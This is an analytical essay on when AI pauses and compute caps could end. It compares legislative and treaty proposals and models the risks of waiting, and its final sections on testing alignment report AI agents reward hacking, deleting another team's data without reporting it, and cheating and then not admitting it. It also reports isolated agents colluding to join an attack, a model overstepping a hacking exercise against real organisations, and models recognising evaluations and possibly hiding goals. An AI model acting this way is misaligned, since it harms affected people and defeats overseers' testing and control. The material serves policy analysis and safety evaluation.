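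The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would end once a new federal regulator was "up and running" and had "established clear rules and model review processes". This is much easier to check than scientific consensus, because anyone can find out whether an agency has staff and has published its rules, though people may disagree about whether the rules are clear. The summary names nobody to declare that the condition has been met. An expert advisory board would give the agency scientific advice, but the proposal does not give it a say in when the pause ends.

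The condition measures the state of the regulator. An agency could write its rules in a year when alignment research made no progress, and public safety would then depend on how well the agency reviewed each model. This is a defensible use of a pause because it gives the government time to build an institution it lacks. The pause would lead to regulation, but creating a regulator would not establish that regulation is enough.

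The condition would also give the president much influence over how long the pause lasts. The new agency would have cabinet rank, so the president would choose its head, subject to Senate approval. The president could shorten the pause by appointing someone who would quickly publish minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the job empty. If the Senate refused to confirm anyone, the pause might last for years without Congress voting to prolong it.

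The permanent ban on superintelligence would also affect what companies could build after the pause ended. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They include systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level. Most researchers use the word for something far beyond human ability, and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the looser definition. A person who broke the ban could face up to twenty years in prison. The models that companies most wanted to build might therefore still be illegal even after the regulator had started work.

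### A deal that its designers expect to break

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the only one of these proposals with a timetable for resuming. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published this recommendation, written as a story, in July 2026. In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but do think people can slow it down until the world is ready.

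The plan begins with a worldwide halt to new training runs while governments negotiate. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* that quotes the scenario at length, training resumes under a joint regime in which leading companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. So the halt, much like the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, ends when governments have built an institution.

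In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the US and China then allow companies to train more capable models from the early 2030s, up to a ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts. Models at that level would be similar enough to current ones that the same alignment methods might mostly work. If the methods failed, guards and other AI systems could still keep the models inside secure data centres, though nobody expects this to work with a superintelligence. Millions or billions of copies of the models would then do research on alignment.

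The pause ends when people are "very certain" that the AI systems are fully aligned. Governments then hand the AI systems what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes control of nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. The scenario's guess for when this happens is around 2040, but the date is not binding. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, note that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. After the handover, the AI systems could take much longer to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, and Alexander would give them until 2100 if they asked.

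Nobody has a good way to measure this kind of certainty because, as Kokotajlo explains in the interview, a clever AI system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needs to. Researchers would then see good behaviour in every test and have no quick way to discover their mistake. He is not sure a decade would be enough to solve the problem, though he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers could do it in a few years.

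Kokotajlo pictures the US and China deciding together whether to raise the limits, with other countries as observers who have little say. The two governments would decide through ongoing talks rather than by applying a treaty clause. He compares this to American and Soviet cooperation during the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant touch about what to do next. Such talks would let the two governments respond to surprises, but would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether they had raised the limits because the evidence was good or because one side had traded the increase for something else.

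The authors' case for moving at all during the deal is that treaties do not last. The *Executive summary* quotes them on the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. If the AI deal is going to fail as well, they would prefer the race to resume "sooner under good conditions, than later during a chaotic race". Astral Codex Ten adds the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived for two years, and gives two more reasons to hurry:

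- Governments might find only about 98.5% of existing chips. The project estimates that a country could use the hidden 1.5% to build a dangerously capable AI in somewhat more than a decade.
- As chips and algorithms improve, a university-sized cluster will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

These are good reasons to doubt that any limit can wait for perfect evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with a pause that is supposed to last until people are very certain. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter writing as a co-author put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040, its target date, at about 50%. The commenter put the chance that a secret project would reach the top-expert level undetected by then at around 10%. Officials who saw the deal failing would be tempted to announce that alignment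 was solved while they still had some control over what came next.

The proposal does at least include a plan for the deal's collapse. Companies would go on building data centres under the deal, so a race that began after a collapse could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the old one. To prevent this, China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country's rival could quickly seize the buildings, so the owner would destroy the chips first. Unlike a snapback, which restores the old limits, this scheme is meant to restore the old amount of compute. It depends on a government destroying an enormous investment on time and without cheating, in the middle of a crisis. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building the data centres is a good idea only if the destruction is reliable, the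 verification works and rapid progress brings large benefits.

For people who doubt any of this, the authors offer an alternative called Plan S, a complete stop. In their preferred version, the world would stop making frontier AI more capable, take "several years to think about things" and plan a safe path, then resume. They consider this a serious alternative that might even be better. They prefer Plan A because they think a full stop could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, leading to another race with little benefit from the delay.

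A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a third course, closer to an ordinary compute control. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of building more data centres, and let research on algorithms continue at the resulting slower pace. The commenter thought this might create a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases. Ending the delay would not require a finding of readiness, because better algorithms would gradually make up for the limited compute.

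### Where the defences come in

None of these proposals makes the strength of computer security or biodefence a condition for lifting the limits. MIRI's misuse controls come closest, but they are meant to keep people from using AI to cause harm and would do little for a hospital that someone attacked anyway. The *Summary* mentions more resilient infrastructure only as something to build with the time gained. MIRI's reason for this is that it expects some AI-enabled attacks to be too hard to defend against.

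Sanders and Casar would have their agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. This safeguard, too, applies to the AI rather than to what it might attack. Plan A recommends substantial defences against biological weapons, although it strongly prefers preventing an attack to limiting its damage. In its scenario, governments also spend a small part of the new wealth on defensive technology. But the pause ends when alignment is solved, even if defences such as cleaner air in schools and a secure power grid are not in place.

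Anyone who wanted a bridge of the kind Buterin describes would therefore have to write the exit criterion almost from scratch. Finke's agreement would lapse if governments could not agree on how to end it, but all of the limits below would continue by default. That protects against lifting a limit too early, so nearly all the remaining risk is of keeping it too long.

| Limit | What ends it | Can anyone measure it? | Who decides | If nobody acts | Role of defences |
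|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's training caps | Suggested only: alignment record, consensus on methods, misuse controls, monitored global project | Poorly | US and China, by consensus | Caps stay | Misuse controls suggested; resilience is a use of the time |
| Ban in the Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support, both necessary | By survey, once someone sets the pass marks | Nobody named | Ban stays | None |
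| Data-centre moratorium | Laws covering a long list, one of which expressly ends it | The express ending, yes; much of the list, no | Congress, subject to a veto | Moratorium stays | None |
| Pause on advanced AI (Sanders and Casar) | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | Mostly, but not whether the rules are good | Nobody named in the summary | Pause stays | Safeguards on AI systems only |
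| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | No condition given; repeal | Not applicable | Congress, subject to a veto | Ban stays | None |
| Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s | Near-certainty that AI systems are aligned | Poorly, because a system could hide its goals | US and China together | Pause continues until the deal breaks | Recommended, but not a condition |

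## The argument for waiting until defences are ready

A bridge of the kind Buterin wants rests on four premises:

1. Defences improve while the limits hold, and fast enough to be worth the wait.
2. The limits hold until the defences are good enough.
3. People can tell that the defences are good enough before they lift the limits.
4. The people in charge then act on that evidence.

Waiting gains nothing if defences do not improve, and dangerous AI arrives anyway if the limits fail early. Whether defences improve and the limits last depends on how attack compares with defence and how quickly a compute limit loses its effect. Even excellent defences would not be enough if nobody could recognise them, or if governments lifted the limits for an unrelated reason. The following sections examine whether people can recognise readiness and whether they would act on it.

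### Whether defences can keep up

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI gives two reasons to doubt that defences will be ready in time. First, some attacks may always be cheap to carry out and practically impossible to defend against. Biological weapons may be an example. Second, some defences would eventually work but come too late. Engineers may one day harden every critical computer system, but AI systems that can attack those computers will probably exist before they finish.

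If defences are running late, that is a reason for a temporary limit, because holding back attackers gives engineers time to finish them. But if some attacks can't be stopped by any defence, that counts against a temporary limit, because the defences would never be ready. MIRI thinks it overwhelmingly likely that at least one technology will make such attacks possible, partly because a superintelligence could invent new kinds of weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology. Nobody can check this prediction yet, because those weapons do not exist.

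Buterin is more hopeful. In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, in one version of which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. He complains in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though doctors in the same story can cure cancer by 2029. He takes the main methods of attack in turn:

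- **Disease:** Cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and simple boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes 18. One case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so this would just about stop it. At the bottom of Buterin's overall range, a tenfold cut, measles would keep spreading.
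- **Hacking:** An attacker with sole use of a superhuman bug-finder could do great damage for a while. If software developers have the same tool, they can find the bugs before they release the program.
- **Persuasion:** People would have AI on their own devices, loyal to them, to warn them of manipulation.

He does not expect complete protection, but an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing. The defences also depend on one another, since sensors and air filters are little use if the attacker can hack them or talk people out of installing them.

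Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that nobody in the story has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the guardians on people's devices would not be loyal either. The leading company's AI systems would build most of the defences and could neglect or sabotage the ones that threatened their plans. A commenter called abramdemski similarly argued that the best AIs in the story are all allies, so any defence that stood in their way might turn out badly or never appear.

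Tom Davidson thought people could catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant. He said outsiders already see AI companies ignore sensible reforms without concluding that the companies are evil. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff, if they wanted the defences, would have far more leverage than a few outside critics, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different.

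Most of this dispute concerns defences that people would build after superintelligence exists. Under a temporary limit, they would build them earlier, using weaker AI systems that are less able to sabotage the work unnoticed. Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress leaves more room to develop and install defensive technology. His objection therefore does little to weaken the case for improving defences under a limit, but it is a strong reason not to lift the limit early in the hope that stronger AI will supply the missing defences.

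In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI questioned whether defensive AI naturally stays ahead. If it does, he asked, why had nobody built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage before those delusions appeared? He added that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast preventive defences. Building defences therefore requires funding as well as the time a pause provides.

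### How a limit slows the defenders

Defenders use AI too, so a compute limit slows their work, and how much depends on the kind of limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that caps training but lets people keep running existing models. Under that regime, defenders would keep their current bug-finding tools but do without better ones. Buterin's pause would slow them much more, making a search for flaws in a power grid's software take ten to a hundred times as long.

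Governments could exempt defensive work from the limits. MIRI's draft treaty allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and a similar clause could cover a model that only designs air filters. A model that finds flaws in software would be harder to exempt because attackers could use it as well as defenders. Inspectors would have to check who was using it and for what. Buterin's all-or-nothing signal would not allow such exemptions.

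*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a lab stops research on stronger models and gives the freed compute to safety research. In Gan's example, a lab that normally spends 50% of its compute on making models stronger and 5% on safety would spend 55% on safety during the pause.

How much this would improve safety is unknown, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling but can delay development by only 12 months before a rival catches up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in total. Without any safety research, the risk from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the lab's compute, they would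 need about 17 months. If research were only half as productive, they would need 34 months, and the regulator could not stay within both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit.

The assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the example is not a forecast. It also covers only loss of control over AI. A shortage of money and builders might limit progress on indoor air far more than a shortage of compute, in which case extra chips would not help much.

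### How fast a training cap wears out

Even if the defences improve, they have to become good enough before the limits stop working. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI's draft reports, a run at its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in year five would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. A legal run under MIRI's cap could therefore match one of those within five years.

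Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the rate at about 3.5, based on how long a task AI systems can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds a median of around 10, but the results range from 2 to 400 and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also gives 10 as its best guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

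MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates between 16× and 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025, and forecasts about 20× for the following year. These rates measure how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce an ability falls once somebody has shown it, which is the rate that matters most for a cap set below the existing frontier.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Whose estimate | What a 10²⁴ run matches after five years | When it matches a 10²⁶ run |
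|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3× | MIRI's draft treaty | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁹ | 2.0 years |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation for one year | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 years |

Nobody knows whether the faster rates could last for five years, so the large numbers in the lower rows are not predictions. The last column is more useful because it covers a shorter period. Raising the rate from threefold to tenfold halves the time before models trained under the cap can match those from the largest recent runs.

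Some evidence also suggests that a cap would slow this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retested techniques behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5. Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as runs get bigger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If future advances work the same way, developers under a cap would gain less from them. But as Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of what MIRI's cap would allow.

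Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If a cap lets people keep running older, larger models, developers could train new ones on their output.

A cap also wouldn't stop people from inventing better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than went into GPT-2 in 2019. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett therefore expects governments to need some restrictions on AI research, like those in MIRI's draft, if they want to hold AI back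 for more than a few months. This is a problem for a bridge, which depends on fast progress in safety research. Inspectors would have to distinguish research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, and some research does both.

Without such restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to have the same effect. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller collections of chips. MIRI's draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. To give the same assurance, that limit would have to fall to five after a year and below a single chip within three. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

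The decline might not be smooth either. According to one estimate in MIRI's draft treaty, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could leave a cap too high before governments had time to react.

### The jump when limits end

While a cap holds, chips and algorithms may keep improving without anyone using them for a large training run, a build-up researchers call an overhang. The first models trained after the cap ends could then be far stronger than the last ones trained before it.

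Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs ends after five years. Companies had probably done runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before it began, so even with their old chips they could immediately do a run a hundred times larger than the cap allowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), each dollar has bought about 49% more AI computing power each year since 2023. If that continued, the same spending would buy about seven times as much after five years, enough for a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, that run would be equivalent to one of about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP using algorithms from the year the cap began.

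AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump like this requires the limit to end suddenly and developers to catch up quickly with where they would have been. A full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Sales of stronger models also help pay for the next ones, and a cap would cut off that money. *Cruxes for overhang* advises thinking about what comes after a ceiling, and perhaps raising it gradually.

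The stored-up compute could even help if somebody controlled the pace. In Gan's example, a lab's compute quadruples each year. A lab that starts a year late can therefore follow the original full-speed schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety. Gan considers a lab that first uses all its compute for safety research and then follows this schedule. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also treats the rival only as a deadline, though a real rival might speed up during the delay.

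So an overhang is mainly a reason not to end a cap all at once. It still makes long pauses riskier, because more unused compute will have built up if governments lose control of how the cap ends.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows the trade-off between these considerations. Let R₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the limits ended today, and suppose defences reduce it at a steady rate k, so that the risk if the limits end after T years is R₀e^(−kT). Each year of waiting also does harm, because medicines arrive late and people go without growth. Let w be this yearly harm, in the same units as the risk. If w is 0.5%, a year's delay is as bad as a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe.

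The total cost of waiting T years is R₀e^(−kT) + wT. Another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than w. The risk falls each year by about k times what is left, so the best moment to lift the limits comes when kR₀e^(−kT) = w. Solving for T gives

T = ln(kR₀/w) / k.

With R₀ = 10%, k = 0.5 and w = 0.5%, T is 4.6 years. By then the risk has fallen to 1% and the loss from waiting is equivalent to 2.3%, for a total of 3.3%, compared with 10% without waiting. With k = 0.04, waiting is never worthwhile, because even the first year removes only about 0.4 percentage points of risk and adds a loss equivalent to 0.5. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress, with T about 6.9 years when k is 0.1 or 0.2.

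The rule also gives a pass mark, because the remaining risk at the best moment to lift the limits is always w/k, or 1% in the first example. This doesn't depend on R₀, so two people who disagree about how dangerous it would be to lift the limits today could still agree on the pass mark, if they agreed on how much is lost by waiting and on the speed of progress.

In the first example, lifting the limits two years too early adds 0.7 percentage points to the total cost, and lifting them two years too late adds 0.4. In this model, lifting them too early always adds more than lifting them too late by the same amount of time, but the difference is small when progress is slow.

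The rule leaves out a lot:

- **Attacks that no defence can stop:** If these make up half of the original 10%, waiting reduces only the other half. The best T falls to 3.2 years, and the risk on lifting is still 6%.
- **Erosion:** Suppose each year also brings a 1% chance that a secret project causes the catastrophe despite the limits. Adding this to w brings T down to about 2.4 years.
- **Overhang:** The longer the wait, the bigger the possible jump, so the risk on lifting might stop falling or even rise.
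- **Learning:** The formula treats k as known from the start. In practice people would find out how fast the defences were improving and change their plans.
- **Partial lifting:** Governments could raise a cap in steps and reverse a step that went badly.

It also measures lost years of progress and the possible death of everyone on the same scale. People who accept every other assumption could still disagree widely about the value of w.

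### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates the harm from waiting by counting deaths. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching it at once would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

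He then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the danger. His formula closely resembles the rule above:

t = ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)) / r

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The yearly loss from waiting is the difference between the two death rates, about 2.4%, which is almost five times the 0.5% in the illustration. With an initial risk of 10% and r = 0.5, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 1.5 years instead of 4.6.

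In most of the cases modelled in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is modest. With an initial risk of 20%, it is 2.6 years if research halves the risk every year, and eight months if research cuts the risk by only a tenth a year. The best delay is long when the initial risk is very high. For an 80% risk that falls by a tenth a year, it is almost 14 years.

Some of the results are fragile. With a 95% risk and no progress at all, launching immediately is the best choice in the basic model, but never launching is best if people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

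The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores future generations and says nothing about consent. Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend counting only existing people as correct, or endorse it all things considered. His earlier work implies that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

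Different people would also choose different dates for lifting the limits. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. An exit criterion that reflected only the interests of those in charge could therefore end the limits too early.

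Bostrom favours developing human-level AI quickly and doing most of the waiting afterwards, before it is widely used. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system, with very rapid gains for weeks or months and good progress for about another year.

The treaty drafters at MIRI want to stop much earlier. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a lab could keep such a model locked up for a year or more. If it could not, Bostrom's late pause would come after the danger had spread. But if the lab could contain the model, an early cap would use up time, and perhaps political goodwill, before researchers had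 the system they most needed to study. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes starting too early and becoming a permanent ban.

In another version of his model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the real risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe still passes four times out of five. Even with tests this crude, the best policy is to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance. This supports exit criteria over a sunset clause, provided the people in charge follow the results.

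### Combining several tests

Deciding when to lift the limits requires evidence about alignment, computer security and biodefence, so there would probably be at least one readiness test for each. Suppose that each test has an 80% chance of passing a world that is ready and a 10% chance of wrongly passing one that isn't, and that the results are independent. If the limits end only when all three tests are passed, the chance that they end is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) in a ready world and 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) in an unready one.

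Passing all three tests is very strong evidence that the world is ready. Suppose people initially see a 20% chance that it is. That estimate should rise to 67% after one test is passed and to 99% after all three are. However, a world that is ready would still fail at least one test about half the time and have to wait. If officials repeated the tests every year with fresh results, a ready world would wait about one extra year on average, which is tolerable unless the losses from waiting are very large.

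The 0.1% figure is misleading because it assumes that all three defences are unready, when it is more likely that only one lags behind. If alignment and computer security are ready but biodefence is not, the chance that all three tests pass is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 6.4%. If biodefence stayed unready for five years and officials tested every year, the chance of all three passing in at least one year would rise to about 28%. To keep the chance below 1% in a single round, the biodefence test would have to wrongly pass an unready defence less than 1.6% of the time.

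The tests might also fail together. The same government could put pressure on all three sets of testers, or the testers could all rely on an AI system that hides its mistakes. If there were a 5% chance that a shared fault made every test pass, a completely unready world would pass all three about 5% of the time, roughly fifty times the rate given by simple multiplication. Adding a fourth or fifth test with the same weakness would barely reduce that figure.

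## Testing whether alignment is ready

The error rates in that last example are made up. Nobody knows how often a real alignment test would pass unsafe models, though several results from 2026 show how it could happen. There is less doubt about the current state of alignment. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "Alignment is not solved". They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release.

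### What "aligned enough" could mean

A government that lifts a cap makes a claim about models that nobody has built yet, some from developers it has never heard of, whereas a company that releases a model only has to show that this one model is safe. The government has to believe that a known training method keeps larger models from doing serious harm against their developers' wishes, except very rarely, and that developers will use it.

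"Very rarely" needs a number, and there are at least two ways to set one. Finke suggests asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of, say, human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As written, Finke's rule would end the agreement when the risk is much lower with it in place, which must be a slip. The sensible version would end the agreement once the two estimates are nearly equal. Another way is to set a maximum acceptable risk. Either way, the experts need evidence, and most of it would come from tests on models.

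### Counting bad behaviour

The most direct test gives a model tasks on which it could cheat, lie or overstep its instructions, and counts how often it does. The security startup Gray Swan includes such a test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. The test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent fools the scoring system or breaks a rule instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

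OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's two best models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If the pass mark were 1%, GPT-6.2 Astra would already pass, but hardly anyone would conclude that the world was ready for models a hundred times larger. The test covers ordinary office and programming tasks, where cheating does limited harm. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but if the end of a worldwide cap depended on the result, developers would build imitations and train on those. The spread between models is also a reason to be cautious about the second half of the claim. One company's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so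 a method that works well in one model may not carry over to the next, and lifting a cap frees every developer, including the worst.

Alignment tests need to observe how models behave, because models may not answer truthfully when asked about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

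### How many clean trials are enough

The failures that matter most for lifting a cap are rare, and rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

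(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% | 2.4 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
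| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

The first row shows the smallest size Gray Swan's cheating test could have, 25 scenarios run five times each. Some scenarios may have several variants, which would add runs. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises that to about 4.7 million. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

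Three million trials at $10 each would cost $30 million, which is affordable, and Gray Swan's public contests have produced 8.5 million conversations with AI models since September 2024. Making the trials independent is harder. If a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, 125 runs of 25 scenarios count as only 25 trials, and the bound rises from 2.4% to about 11%. AI agents can also fail together. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

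The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the 2026 record on this is poor. That same month AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A failure that common has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 13 trials, yet Anthropic concedes that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Even a million more trials of the old kind might not have helped. The company has since added a hacking exercise that the model can win only by breaking the rules.

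### Timed attacks on safeguards

Another kind of test measures how long it takes paid testers to make a model do something its developers have forbidden, such as helping with a weapon. This test covers only misuse, so a model that refuses every such request could still pursue goals of its own.

The 3/n rule helps explain the trial that Finke describes, in which a system withstood 3,000 hours of attack and members of the public then broke it within five days. Although no attack fully succeeded in those 3,000 hours, the system could still have had a weakness that takes 1,000 hours to find on average. If 200 members of the public try for five hours each, they spend 1,000 hours in a day. The two results are therefore consistent, but the trial was too short to support the conclusion that people wanted to draw from it. Finke notes that 3,000 hours is less than a model faces in ordinary use.

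Gray Swan's contests are much larger. One set of results on its tracker covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to break 26 models, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. In the November 2026 contest, which included 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 11.4% against the easiest.

A success rate per attempt understates the risk, because attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.3% chance of success on each one would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The pass mark for lifting a cap should therefore be based on what a persistent attacker can achieve. One possible pass mark is that nobody gets usable help with any of a list of weapons tasks in 100,000 hours of trying. That would put the rate below about one success per 33,000 hours.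 If a million people a year each spent an hour trying, up to 30 could still succeed, and they could tell others how they did it.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking can pass any number of behavioural tests. Testers would like a model to act the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test, a property that cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

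Newer models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In an earlier study of sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

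A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because of that suspicion, or it might be a careful model that considers the possibility every time and does the right thing regardless. The 96% therefore doesn't show that the results are wrong, but running the test again cannot show which explanation is right.

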